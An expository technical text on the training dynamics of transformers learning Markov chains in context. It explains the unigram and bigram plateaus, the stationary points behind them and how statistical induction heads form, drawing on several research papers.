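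## The stages of training, from uniform guesses to n-gram statistics

A transformer trained on fresh Markov chains approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor in stages. On chains of order 1, the loss quickly falls to about the level of the unigram estimator and stays there for much of the run. Then it drops sharply to about the level of the bigram estimator. Higher-order chains usually add more of these stages.

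### Two drops on chains of order 1

Edelman and colleagues' basic experiments used Markov chains with two or three states. The plots cover about 125,000 training sequences, or roughly 2,000 steps, and a run took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

During training, the researchers repeatedly computed the test loss and the KL divergences between the model's prediction and three reference predictions, all for the position after the last token. The references were the uniform prediction, the unigram prediction, and the bigram prediction with one added to each bigram count.

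A calculation for two states shows how large the two drops should be. A uniform guess has an expected divergence of about 0.21 nats from the true row. This is slightly more than the 0.193 for a row drawn at random, because a chain spends more time in states it rarely leaves, and their rows are more lopsided. Predicting from the exact stationary distribution reduces the divergence to about 0.08, and the add-one bigram estimator reduces it to about 0.01 after 100 tokens. The first drop accounts for nearly two thirds of the total improvement, although the network has not yet learned anything about the order of the tokens.

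The divergences show that the plateau is a unigram stage. Early in training, the network moves closer to both the unigram and the bigram predictions, and by the plateau it is much closer to the unigram ones. It approaches both because a state that is common overall also tends to be common after any particular state. Around the second drop, the network begins to use the current token, so its divergence from the bigram predictions falls while its divergence from the unigram predictions rises.

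### Attention before and after the second drop

Edelman and colleagues show the attention patterns of a three-state network after about 3,000, 92,000 and 121,000 sequences. Both layers spread their attention almost evenly after 3,000 sequences, and after 121,000 they show the pattern of the statistical induction head.

The middle point is close to the second drop. By then the first layer attends slightly more to tokens an odd number of steps back, such as one, three or five, although only the token one step back is useful. No single distance gets more than a few per cent of the attention. After the drop, nearly all the attention goes to the token one step back. The preference for odd distances also appears in a two-state network after about 64,000 sequences.

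It is harder to tell when the second layer learns its part. Edelman and colleagues think it learns first, which fits their analysis of a simplified model. But an attention map doesn't show directly how far the second layer's weights have developed, because the second layer compares the current token with the first layer's output at each position. While the first layer is still averaging over many tokens, those outputs are all similar, so even a second layer with the right weights would spread its attention widely. In an early draft, Edelman and colleagues warn that the second layer's attention can change dramatically when only the first layer changes, and they call the evidence from the full transformer less clear than that from the simplified model.

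### A further stage for each added token

Edelman and colleagues trained a network with three heads in each layer on 200-token sequences from order-2 Markov chains with three states. The network went through four stages, in which its output was closest first to uniform predictions, then to unigram, bigram and trigram predictions. Long plateaus separated the sharp drops in loss.

The lengths of these plateaus, counted in training sequences, are a poor measure of how much harder trigrams are to learn. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 0.03 for the trigram run and 0.00003 for the order-1 networks, a thousandfold difference.

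In an early draft, Edelman and colleagues state that networks with one head per layer could not do better than the bigram estimator. In the published NeurIPS version, they say only that these networks did not reach a low loss during training. Rajaraman and colleagues later succeeded with longer training, so Edelman and colleagues had probably mistaken a long plateau for a limit of the architecture, since either would leave the loss flat at the end of a run.

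Varre and colleagues tracked the attention heads while training a simplified transformer on trigram data. They used five states, 32 tokens per sequence and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The model has two heads in the first layer and one in the second. Attention in the first layer depends only on position, so each head's role is easy to read from its weights. Training ran for 16,384 steps of 128 sequences each, about two million sequences in total.

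The sequences are very short for this task, since 30 transitions spread over 25 contexts give little more than one observation per context on average. The low Dirichlet parameter partly makes up for this. When a context has appeared once before, the best prediction assigns a probability of 0.43 to the token that followed it, compared with 0.33 at alpha = 1.

The two heads did not divide the work between them from the start:

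- At first, both attended evenly to all earlier positions, which gives the second layer nothing useful to match.
- On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. One head would have been enough for this, and the network behaved like a bigram estimator.
- One head then moved to the token two steps back while the other stayed in place, and the loss dropped to its final level.

Varre and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary attention-only transformer, three states and alpha = 1, using either fixed or learned embeddings. The order of events was the same, but the two heads did not always learn to attend to the previous token at the same time. In some cases only one head had formed by the bigram plateau, so duplicate heads are common at this stage but not necessary for it.

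For chains of order 3, Varre and colleagues show a test loss curve that plateaus at the losses of the unigram, bigram and trigram estimators before dropping to the 4-gram level. This extends the pattern by one step, but a match in loss is weaker evidence than the divergences and attention maps available for shorter contexts. Estimates from raw counts have infinite expected loss, so the plotted estimator losses must involve some smoothing or a minimum probability.

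### Why the newest token comes first

A bigram model is simpler than a trigram model, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why the network learns it first. A network could also predict from the token two steps back while ignoring the current one, which would be about as simple as a bigram model, and the data give no strong reason to avoid it. Varre and colleagues point out that when the prior over transition matrices is uniform, the most recent token is no more important than the older ones in the context.

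Even so, in five runs with different random seeds, the network never attended to the token two steps back before it attended to the previous one. Five runs are not many, and the text states only that the previous token came first "more often".

They suggest that the reason lies in the architecture. The current token is already in the residual stream at the position where the network makes its prediction. To match it, the network needs only one copying head, which copies the preceding token into each earlier position. To match the token before the current one, the network would have to copy that token to the current position and also copy the token two steps back into each earlier position. In the two-layer circuit, this takes two different heads. It is therefore easier for the network to match the current token first and add the older token afterwards. Varre and colleagues present their version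 of this explanation as a conjecture.

### What changes with seeds, states and architecture

Edelman and colleagues trained ten networks on three-state Markov chains, each with a different random seed for the initial weights and training data. The test loss dropped twice in all ten runs, with a plateau in between, but the second drop came at different times. The comparison covers only test loss, and most of the paper's other plots, including those of attention, show a single run. The general shape of the loss curve is therefore better established than the details of any one stage.

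The intermediate stages depend more on the experimental setup:

| Experiment | Order | States | Tokens | Plateaus before the final drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, attention only | 1 | 2 or 3 | 100 | unigram |
| Edelman and colleagues, with MLPs | 1 | 3 | 100 | unigram |
| Edelman and colleagues, attention only | 1 | 8 | 200 | unigram |
| Edelman and colleagues, three heads per layer | 2 | 3 | 200 | unigram, bigram |
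| Varre and colleagues, simplified | 2 | 5 | 32 | unigram, bigram |
| Varre and colleagues, with MLPs | 2 | 5 | 64 | unigram only |

The last row is an exception. When Varre and colleagues added MLPs, the network went from the unigram plateau to the final solution without stopping at the bigram level. Only after the plateau did a single first-layer head learn to attend to the last two tokens, and it learned both together, so there was no period in which the network used just one. The sequence of n-gram stages therefore depends on whether the architecture adds context one token at a time, not on the data alone.

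On chains of order 1, Edelman and colleagues found that adding MLPs made the training curves slightly noisier but left the unigram plateau in place. No context length falls between those of the unigram and bigram estimators, so there is no intermediate stage for the network to skip.

The unigram stage is harder to see with more states, so Edelman and colleagues used longer sequences for eight states. In their draft, they attributed the difficulty to the small difference between unigram and bigram predictions, but in the published version they attribute it to the difference between unigram and uniform predictions.

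A rough calculation supports the published explanation. With eight states, a uniform guess is on average about 0.36 nats from the true row of the transition matrix. Knowing the exact stationary distribution reduces this gap by only about 0.05 nats, or 14%, compared with about 60% for two states. The network also has to estimate the frequencies from the sequence. For eight states, sampling error in the raw frequencies adds about 0.035 nats of error after 100 tokens, which offsets most of the unigram estimator's possible gain, and about 0.018 nats after 200.

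At 100 tokens, the loss still plateaued before the final drop, but the divergences no longer showed clearly whether the network was using frequencies or guessing uniformly. A researcher who plots only the loss could therefore see the usual plateau and mistake it for a unigram stage.

Short sequences also make the final drop smaller. With three states, a ten-token sequence contains about three earlier transitions from the current state. Even the best predictor then improves on a uniform guess by less than half as much as it would if it knew the current state's row of the transition matrix. Edelman and colleagues estimate that the sequence length must grow at least in proportion to the square of the number of states, because the matrix has that many entries.

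Labels such as "bigram stage" are also less exact for short sequences. Varre and colleagues note that researchers don't know precisely which estimator a transformer learns at finite length, even at the end of training, so the intermediate stages are especially hard to identify. In a 32-token sequence, a smoothed trigram estimator and a mixture of bigram and trigram counts may give similar predictions.

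### How sudden the drops are

Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on the quantity plotted. The softmax alone can turn steady growth in an attention score into a steep rise in attention. Suppose a first-layer head chooses among 100 positions, and the previous position's score exceeds all the others by the same amount:

| Score advantage | Share of attention on the previous position |
|---|---|
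| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 97% |

If the score advantage grew at a constant rate, the attention share would still stay low for a while, rise quickly and then level off. This is an illustration, not a measurement of the scores in the experiments, but it shows why an attention map can look nearly uniform while the weights are already changing. The preference for odd distances before the second drop is direct evidence that the weights change this early.

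This early change does not contradict the abrupt transition found by Lavie and colleagues, who compared separate networks trained on different amounts of data. Edelman and colleagues also cite a general warning by Schaeffer and co-authors that changes in deep learning can look discontinuous under one measure but continuous under another.

The coloured stages in the divergence plots also make the changes look sharper. Edelman and colleagues shade each part of the run according to which reference prediction is closest to the network's, so the colour would change as soon as two curves crossed, even if the network moved very slowly from unigram to bigram predictions. The steepness of the curves is better evidence of a rapid change than the boundary between the colours.

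The second drop in loss comes at a different time for each seed, so averaging the ten loss curves would turn ten sharp drops into a more gradual decline. Averaging over token positions would also make the drop smaller than it is at the last token, because early positions have few preceding transitions to count.

The network's predictions improve in bursts, even if some of its weights change more steadily. In all ten runs, the test loss changes little for a long time and then falls quickly. This plateau is not an artefact of plotting, because the test loss is a smooth function of the predicted probabilities, with no threshold that could hide steady progress.

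## Why training stalls: unigram minima and near-stationary points

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. Where the gradient is zero, plain gradient descent stops, even if other weights would give a much lower loss. The plateaus at the unigram and bigram losses therefore suggest that the gradient is close to zero around weights that implement these estimators.

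### Minima, saddles and near-stationary points

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. It can be a local minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, like the height of the ground at the top of a mountain pass. Gradient descent stops at either one because it follows only the local slope. A small change to the weights can be enough to escape a saddle point, but not a local minimum. At a near-stationary point, the gradient is almost zero, so training continues very slowly.

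Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, that affect its predictions only through their product, and the loss is (1 − uv)². At u = v = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is zero, because changing one weight alone leaves the product at zero. Increasing both weights lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it, so this point is a saddle. Nearby points are near-stationary. At u = v = 0.01 both slopes are about −0.02, compared with −0.75 at u = v = 0.5.

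Now let the best product be −1, so that the loss is (1 + uv)², and require u and v to be equal. The product is then u², which can't be negative, so the constraint turns the saddle at zero into a minimum, with the loss rising in both directions.

### A unigram minimum for one fixed chain

Something very similar happens in the one-layer transformers that Makkuva and colleagues trained on a single two-state chain with switching probabilities p and q. The constraint is weight tying, a common practice in language models, in which the network uses the same vector to encode an input token and to read out the prediction.

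If the current state is x (0 or 1), the next state is 1 with probability p + x × (1 − p − q). State 1 is more likely after a 1 than after a 0 when p + q is below 1, and less likely when p + q is above 1, in which case the chain tends to alternate. When p + q equals 1, the current state doesn't help predict the next one, so predicting from the stationary distribution is optimal.

A network can ignore its input by setting the encoding and readout vectors to zero. An output bias of ln(p/q) then gives state 1 its stationary probability, p/(p + q), at every position. Makkuva and colleagues prove that this is a stationary point if the output weights of the attention and feed-forward layers are also zero. Its type depends on the chain and on weight tying:

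| Chain | Tied weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| p + q > 1 | local minimum | saddle |
| p + q < 1 | local minimum or saddle, depending on other weights | saddle |

The theorem for separate weights covers only p + q > 1. The entry for p + q < 1 follows from the approximation below.

Let s be the amount by which a current state of 1 raises the logit for 1 as the next state. For small s, and with the bias adjusted to match,

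loss ≈ unigram loss − s × (1 − p − q) × pq / (p + q)².

With tied weights and no contribution from the other layers, s is the squared length of the encoding vector, so it can't be negative. For p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, a small increase in s lowers the loss by 0.12 times that increase, so training can move away from the unigram solution. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, a small increase in s raises the loss by 0.07 times that increase, so the network is stuck at the unigram solution. With separate weights, s is the dot product of two different vectors and can have either sign, so there is always a small change in s that lowers the loss.

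Even a chain with p + q < 1 can have a minimum here because of the positional encodings, which the approximation leaves out. The readout vector also acts on these encodings. If they differ strongly between positions, a larger readout vector makes the predictions vary with position, and this can raise the loss by more than using the current state lowers it.

When p + q > 1, the tied network can do better than the unigram minimum. Makkuva and colleagues show that with suitable weights it predicts the correct probabilities for every p and q. For alternating chains, their construction uses the feed-forward layer to reverse the effect of the current state. This requires fairly large weights, so no small step from the unigram solution can achieve it.

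The experiments agree with the theory. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the tied network predicted the stationary probability of 0.385 at every position. Its readout vector had a length of about 0.01, and its bias was about −0.4, close to ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. Its loss was therefore about 0.666 nats, when 0.619 was possible. The network with separate weights learned the correct probabilities. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, both networks did. Tied networks "often" ended up in the minimum for p + q > 1, so some runs may have avoided it.

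### The effect of the starting weights

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, work out which starting weights lead to the unigram minimum. In trained one-layer networks, they found that each weight matrix was close to rank one, meaning that all its rows were multiples of a single row. This lets them reduce the tied network to two numbers: e sets the size of the encoding, and w sets the strength and sign of the feed-forward layer. Attention contributes almost nothing after training on such a chain, so the main analysis leaves it out. The effect of the current state is then

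s = e² × (1 + 2w|w|).

This is negative only if w is below −1/√2, or about −0.71. When e is zero, the network predicts the stationary distribution whatever the value of w. All these settings have the same loss, but w determines what kind of stationary point each one is:

| w, with e = 0 | p + q < 1 | p + q > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| above −0.71 | local maximum | local minimum |
| −0.71 | saddle | saddle |
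| below −0.71 | local minimum | local maximum |

Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and have the same loss, even though one is trapped and the other is about to improve.

The table also shows that tied networks have unigram minima for p + q < 1. The earlier experiments probably missed them because training usually starts from small random weights, where w is above −0.71. From there, training tends to succeed on chains with p + q < 1 and get stuck on the others.

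Makkuva and colleagues study where each starting point leads under gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They show that e² − w² − sign(w) × ln|w| stays constant during training, where sign(w) is 1 for positive w and −1 for negative w. The starting point therefore determines the curve that the weights follow, and training ends at the stationary point on that curve.

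For p + q > 1, every start with w at or above zero leads to the unigram minimum. The derivative of w|w| vanishes at zero, so w can't cross it to become negative. From a start with w between −0.71 and 0, training escapes only if the size of e is greater than

√(w² − ln|w| − 0.85).

This threshold is about 0.31 at w = −0.5 and 1.75 at w = −0.02. An initialization with both numbers close to zero is far below it.

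*Local to Global* proposes starting with a larger encoding and a negative w, which leads to the correct solution for both kinds of chain. Makkuva and colleagues tested this on the full one-layer network with tied weights, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. With random initial weights (standard deviation 0.02), the network ended at the unigram loss. It reached the bigram loss when all entries of the encoding vector started at 0.5, those of the first feed-forward matrix at 1, and those of the second at −1. This result supports using the reduced model to reason about the full one, but it covers only one chain.

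They also add a simplified, linear form of attention to the reduced model. Gradient flow still always ends at a stationary point, but they could not determine exactly which initial weights lead to which stationary points. Simulations from small random weights gave much the same results as without attention.

### Deeper networks, longer contexts and fresh chains

Makkuva and colleagues found that networks with two or more layers eventually learned the correct probabilities for every p and q, with or without weight tying. The loss first levelled off at the unigram value and then dropped again. This plateau looks like the one on fresh chains, but their paper has no theorem for it.

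They also tried a fixed chain of order 2 in which the next token depends only on the token two steps back. The networks stayed at the unigram loss at every depth tested, despite a wide search over training settings. Restricting attention to a short window of recent tokens solved the problem, and the one-layer network learned the chain with windows of up to about 50 tokens but failed with 100. One possible reason is that a head that starts with uniform attention gives the relevant token less weight in a longer window (1/100 rather than 1/50), which weakens the signal that guides learning.

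Makkuva and colleagues describe these failed runs as reaching a bad local minimum. The runs may just as well have ended on a long plateau, as the single-head networks of Edelman and colleagues probably did.

All these results are for a single chain, whose probabilities the network can store in its weights. The unigram solution is then a number in the output bias. When each sequence comes from a fresh chain, the stationary distribution changes with every sequence, so the network needs attention to count tokens even for a unigram prediction. How the current token should affect the prediction also changes. If p and q are uniformly random, p + q is above 1 for half of the chains, and no fixed value of s suits them all. The theorem about tied weights therefore can't explain the plateau on fresh chains.

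### When prediction errors cancel

Varre and colleagues supply one by asking when the gradient vanishes for a model that uses too little context. For each weight, the slope of the loss is the average of

(predicted probability − true probability) × (change in the log of the predicted probability per unit change in the weight),

summed over all possible next tokens. The average runs over chains and sequences. The second factor, called the score, measures how sensitive the prediction is to the weight. The slope can be zero even if the predictions are wrong, provided that the errors cancel after multiplication by the score.

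Take the chain with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3 again. A unigram model gives state 1 a probability of 0.4:

| Current state | Share of the time | True probability of 1 | Error of the unigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The average error is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0. If a weight affects the prediction equally in both states, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is therefore zero. If a weight affects the prediction only when the current state is 0, only the error of +0.2 counts, and the slope is not zero. The unigram model is therefore a stationary point if no small change to a single weight makes the predictions depend on the current state.

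The general condition has two parts. The score must depend only on the chain and the last few tokens, and the model must predict the true probabilities given those tokens. The errors then cancel over the older tokens, so the gradient is exactly zero.

For a bigram model on a chain of order 2, for example, the condition requires the errors after B A and C A to cancel, and likewise for every other current token. They cancel if the model predicts the correct average over everything that can precede A. The condition applies to any architecture trained with cross-entropy loss, and the retained tokens don't have to be the most recent ones. It is sufficient for a stationary point but not necessary.

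### Copying heads that are switched off

Varre and colleagues apply the condition to transformers using their two-layer construction, which has one copying head for each earlier token. The model outputs probabilities directly, so it has no final softmax. Switching off the heads for the more distant tokens leaves a k-gram model, which predicts from the last k − 1 tokens.

They switch off a head in two places, so that it writes nothing into the residual stream and the second layer gives no weight to the block where its output would go. If only the first setting changes, the second layer ignores the token the head writes, and if only the second changes, that layer reads an empty block. Neither change affects the prediction, so the slope of the loss is zero for both, just as for u and v. The head's attention scores have no effect either, because there is nothing to copy. A small change to any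 one of these weights therefore leaves the prediction the same, even though using older tokens would improve it.

The weights still in use need a separate argument. When attention scores are large, the active heads put nearly all their attention on the right positions, and small changes to the scores hardly alter this. One set of weights in the second layer remains sensitive. These weights could make the layer favour some matching positions over others based on the token there, such as by giving more attention to every C that follows an A. This would raise the predicted probability of C after A, but if the model already predicts the correct average for that probability, the change brings no improvement on average.

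Varre and colleagues also give a version of the bigram model in which every head copies the previous token. This matches their main training run, where both heads did so on the bigram plateau.

### How close to zero the gradient is

The k-gram model meets the condition exactly only with infinitely large attention scores and infinitely long sequences. Theorem 4.1 bounds the gradient when both are finite. With c as the scale of the attention scores, the size of the gradient is at most of order

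√c × (average squared error of the k-gram frequencies) + T × √c × e^(−c).

The first part comes from counting in a finite sequence, and the second from attention that leaks to the wrong positions. Varre and colleagues state that the counting error falls exponentially with T. They conclude that the gradient vanishes only in the limit, as c and T grow in proportion, so they call the solutions near-stationary.

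The exponential rate can't be right for an average squared error. If a token has probability r and the estimate uses N independent observations, the average squared error of its frequency is r × (1 − r)/N. For a fair coin this is 0.0025 after 100 tosses and 0.00025 after 1,000. Markov chain counts normally behave the same way, with N growing in proportion to T, so the squared error falls as 1/T. The probability that the frequency is wrong by more than some fixed amount does fall exponentially.

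The conclusion still holds after this correction, but the bound shrinks more slowly. If c grows in proportion to T, the bound falls as 1/√T. It falls faster if c grows only as 2 ln T, which is enough to suppress the leaking attention without inflating the counting error.

The proof raises another doubt, since it appears to treat one error as squared when it should not be. The unsquared error falls only as 1/√T, and the bound then changes as follows:

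| Growth of c | Bound with the squared error | Bound with the unsquared error |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to T | 1/√T | does not shrink |
| 2 ln T | √(ln T) / T | √(ln T) / √T |

The unsquared version is probably too pessimistic, because frequencies are too high about as often as they are too low, and these errors partly cancel in the gradient. With either version, the gradient vanishes for long sequences if c grows slowly enough, so the main claim holds even though the paper's rate does not.

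The theorem gives little quantitative guidance at the sequence lengths used in the experiments. A 32-token sequence over five states contains about six transitions out of each state, and with the experiments' Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the squared error of a bigram row is about 0.1. The theorem also leaves out constant factors. When training uses every position, predictions early in a sequence rely on very few counts, and their gradients need not vanish.

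Varre and colleagues also measured the gradient during training. It stayed small on the plateaus and rose sharply when the loss dropped, both in the simplified network and in one with MLPs. This fits the theorem but only weakly supports it, since one would expect a small gradient whenever the loss barely changes.

The stall also depends on the optimizer. The main runs used Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a small gradient alone would not slow it much. Adam slows down when gradients from successive batches point in different directions and cancel. This can happen near a stationary point, where the average gradient vanishes but the gradients of individual batches need not.

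### Time and direction of escape

How long training stays near a point where the gradient is almost zero depends on the size of that gradient, but also on how close the weights come to the point, how strongly the loss curves downward around it, and how much noise the batches add. Theorem 4.1 doesn't establish that these points are saddles. Varre and colleagues expect curvature or noise to carry training past them, but leave analyzing how this happens to future work.

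The theorem also does not determine which solution the network learns next. Varre and colleagues sketch an extension showing that models that match only an older token, such as the one two steps back, would also be near-stationary for sequences of a fixed length. Yet in their five runs, the networks learned to use the previous token first. They also outline how the result would extend to networks with MLPs, but their MLP network skipped the bigram plateau. Training could therefore stall at more points than it reaches in any one run.

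## How training leaves the unigram plateau, and whether the unigram solution slows it

The two layers of a statistical induction head are of little use without each other. When the first layer averages over all earlier tokens, every position carries nearly the same average, so the second layer has almost nothing to match. Attending to the previous token in the first layer, in turn, doesn't change any prediction unless the second layer uses the result. The attention scores of the two layers therefore behave like two weights that affect the loss only through their product, so both have small gradients when they are near zero.

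Even so, all ten of Edelman and colleagues' runs left the plateau, and their loss approached that of the bigram estimator. The gradient at the unigram solution is small but not zero, and two simplified models show where it comes from.

### A minimal model with two sets of weights

Edelman and colleagues reduce the two-layer transformer to two sets of trainable weights. The first layer has one score for each distance, and a softmax turns these scores into attention shares. The second layer has a V × V table W. The entry W(a, b) sets how much a position counts when the current token is a and the first layer has copied b into that position. There is no softmax in the second layer, so the output is

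logit of s = sum, over all positions i that hold s and all distances d, of (share of distance d) × W(current token, token d steps before i).

The model can express both the bigram and the unigram solution. Its logits are transition counts if the whole share is on distance 1 and W is the identity matrix, and they are proportional to token counts if the shares are equal and all entries of W are the same. When the model is trained from zero weights with plain stochastic gradient descent, its loss falls in two stages, much like that of the full transformer.

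### The first two gradient steps

At the start every entry of W is zero, so the second layer ignores the first, and the distance scores have a gradient of exactly zero. The first step can only change W. With P(a, s) for the probability that s follows a, and π for the stationary distribution, it raises W(a, b) in proportion to

T × average over chains of π(a) × π(b) × [sum over s of P(a, s) × π(s) − 1/V],

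plus terms that grow only as ln T. The bracket compares two probabilities. One is the chance that the token after a equals a token picked at random from a long sequence, and the other is the chance of guessing it uniformly.

For two states and uniformly drawn rows, this average is 0.045 when a and b are the same token and 0.011 when they differ. The diagonal of W, which does the matching, therefore grows four times as fast as the rest.

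The first layer still returns token frequencies, so W(a, b) only controls how strongly the network relies on token counts when a is the current token and b is common. Token counts help most in lopsided sequences, where the current token is usually the common one. Training therefore favors the diagonal entries W(a, a) for a reason that has little to do with transitions.

Once W favours the diagonal, the distance scores have something to gain. The second step raises the score of distance d in proportion to

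ln((T + 1)/(d + 1)) × average over chains of the sum over u and s of π(u)² × P(u, s) × [P_d(u, s) − π(s)],

where P_d(u, s) is the probability of being in s, d steps after u. The uniform part of W contributes nothing, because the attention shares always sum to 1 and shifting them between distances leaves their total unchanged. Edelman and colleagues prove that distance 1 gets the largest increase, for two states with uniformly drawn rows and for one mixture of chains with more states.

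After these two steps, with suitable step sizes, the output is a weighted sum of transition counts and token counts. In the two-state case, the transition counts have about three times the weight of the token counts.

The proof uses a step size of order 1/T² for the first step and at least order T for the second, because the signal for W grows in proportion to T, while the signal for the distance scores grows only as ln T. In ordinary training both layers use similar step sizes, so the first layer would lag behind the second. The proof establishes the order in which the layers learn, but it can't be used to predict how long the plateau lasts, because its step sizes are free choices.

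### Why tokens three steps back gain too

The second step also strengthens distances that the finished circuit doesn't use. For two states, the average in the formula has these values:

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the score | 0.011 | 0.034 | −0.002 | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.007 |

The proof gives the first three values, and the rest follow from the same formula. Odd distances gain, while even distances from 2 onwards lose slightly. In their published paper, Edelman and colleagues suggest that this pattern is related to the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, but they don't analyze the connection. In their early draft, which uses a slightly different model, they derive the pattern for two states from the powers of one eigenvalue.

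For two states that eigenvalue is λ = 1 − p − q, where p and q are the switching probabilities. It is positive if the chain tends to stay in its state and negative if it tends to alternate. The correlation between tokens n steps apart is λ^n. The token three steps back is two steps from the previous token, so their correlation is λ², and they tend to match in both kinds of chain. The token two steps back is one step from the previous token, so their correlation is λ, which nearly cancels over many chains because its sign varies.

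Real transformers show a preference for odd distances shortly before the second drop. This is good evidence for this account, because we wouldn't expect it if the network were simply searching for the one useful distance.

One weakness of the minimal model as an explanation of the plateau is that its analysis starts before the plateau, from zero weights, where the prediction is uniform. The first step of the analysis includes the move towards token counts.

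### Two numbers that start near zero

Gibson and colleagues do begin there. They simplify a two-layer transformer for the limit of unlimited training chains, where the names of the states are arbitrary and the weights can treat all states alike. This leaves eight independent parameters, apart from the positional scores.

The prediction in this reduced transformer is a weighted average of four contributions:

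- the current token itself, which amounts to predicting a repeat;
- the tokens that the first layer attends to;
- the tokens that the second layer attends to;
- the tokens that the second layer collects indirectly, by attending to what the first layer wrote at each position.

Repeating the current token is a poor guess on average, so training quickly removes the first contribution. The other three have a weight of about 1/3 each. While attention is uniform, all three produce token frequencies, so the model is at the unigram plateau.

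The two attention parameters that matter are δ, the extra score the first layer gives the previous token, and β, which sets how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the first layer has stored the current token. Both start near zero. Most of the others stay at zero during training. The statistical induction head is the limit in which δ and β are large and only the third contribution remains.

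If one replaces the sums over a sequence by their expected values, the first term that changes the loss is the product βδ. The plateau would then be an exact saddle point, and nothing would explain why networks increase both numbers instead of decreasing both, since the product is positive either way. Gibson and colleagues find the answer in small correlations that this approximation discards. Near the plateau,

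loss ≈ unigram loss − c(β) × β − c(δ) × δ,

and both coefficients are positive.

### The push on the previous-token head

The coefficient for δ comes mainly from the first layer's direct contribution to the output. If the first layer attends more to the previous token, this contribution raises the predicted probability that the same token comes next, so after B A it makes B more likely. This doesn't involve looking up earlier transitions, but over random chains it's slightly more accurate than predicting from frequencies.

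The reason is that a chain can be back in its starting state after two steps in two ways. It can go through another state, which involves two independent rows of the matrix, or it can stay put twice, which involves the square of a single probability. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average. With ten states and uniformly drawn rows, the probability of staying averages 0.1, but its square averages 0.018 instead of 0.010. Summed over the ten states, the excess is

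F = (V − 1) / (alpha × V² + V),

or about 0.08. The previous token is one position among T, so c(δ) is approximately F/(3T).

For two states, F is the average of λ², the quantity that underlies the odd distances in the minimal model. Whether a chain tends to stay in its current state or to alternate, it is likely to be in the same state two steps later.

### The push on matching

The coefficient for β comes mainly from the second layer's own contribution. Suppose B often follows A in a sequence. The first layer still averages over everything up to each position, but the token just before a B is more likely than usual to be an A, so the averages at B positions contain slightly more A's. If the current token is A, attending more to positions whose averages contain more A's favours B, which is a likely continuation.

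At position i the extra A is one token among i, so the effect is of order 1/i. Summing over the sequence gives H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T, which is about ln T + 0.58, and

c(β) ≈ I × H / (3T).

Here *I* measures how far the rows of the transition matrix differ from the stationary distribution, and it is zero only if the next token doesn't depend on the current one. For ten states, a rough estimate of *I* is 0.08, about the same as *F*. At 1,024 tokens *H* is 7.5, so β should rise roughly seven times as fast as δ. Matching also comes first in the minimal model, although the early signal there has a different source.

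Both coefficients shrink as sequences get longer, which fits the earlier argument that the gradient vanishes only in that limit.

### The drop and the length of the plateau

At first β and δ grow at a steady rate and the loss hardly changes. But each also makes the other grow faster. As the first layer attends more to the previous token, the surplus of A's before B grows, which makes matching in the second layer more useful. That matching in turn makes it more useful to store the previous token clearly. In a rough expansion of the reduced model, the indirect push on δ is about β times the push on β itself. At 1,024 tokens, this indirect push exceeds the direct one once β passes about 0.13.

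When both numbers are of order one, the softmax makes attention respond much more steeply, and Gibson and colleagues describe the loss surface there as a cliff. The weights move gradually towards the cliff's edge throughout the plateau, so the drop in loss doesn't depend on a rare fluctuation.

Because β is the faster of the two, it sets the pace, and the length of the plateau should be proportional to T/H, or about T/ln T. This applies when training scores only the prediction after the last token. Training usually scores every position, and short prefixes give stronger pushes because H/T is larger for them. Averaging over all prefix lengths gives approximately 2T/(ln T)². Only ratios between the values below are meaningful, since the learning rate and the data set the unit:

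| T | Last token scored, T/ln T | Every position scored, 2T/(ln T)² |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 148 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 909 | 202 |

By these formulas, scoring every position shortens the plateau by a factor of (ln T)/2, or about 3.5 at 1,024 tokens.

Gibson and colleagues report that the first formula holds in the reduced transformer and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. Both tests scored only the last token. The transformer test used gradient descent with momentum, which fits the law's assumption that a weaker gradient slows learning. The plateaus that Edelman and colleagues observed need not follow either formula, because they trained their transformers with a version of Adam, whose rescaling offsets small gradients.

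To test what makes δ grow, Gibson and colleagues resampled the second-to-last token of each sequence after generating it. This removes the link between that token and the next one, and so the advantage of predicting a return, but keeps the long-range statistics. The theory then predicts that β still grows in proportion to training time t, while δ, which now depends on β, grows as t². The reduced transformer matched both predictions. With the original sequences, β and δ both grew in proportion to t. Because the intervention changed how δ grew without changing how β grew, it supports the theory much more strongly than a good fit to a loss curve would.

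### The case that unigrams slow training down

The network learns token frequencies before transitions, and Edelman and colleagues argue that this delays learning the transitions. They attribute the delay to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. They contrast this with work by Abbe and co-authors in which simple partial solutions can speed up learning.

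Their main evidence comes from changing the training chains. In a doubly stochastic transition matrix, the columns sum to 1 as well as the rows. Its stationary distribution is uniform, so predicting from token frequencies is no better than guessing. At the other extreme, the matrix's rows are all the same, so the current token doesn't affect the next one, and the unigram estimator is optimal with enough context.

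Edelman and colleagues trained two groups of transformers on three-state Markov chains. They trained one group only on doubly stochastic chains and the other on a mixture of 75% doubly stochastic chains and 25% chains whose transition matrices have identical rows. They tested both groups on the original task, where transition matrices are drawn uniformly from all possible ones.

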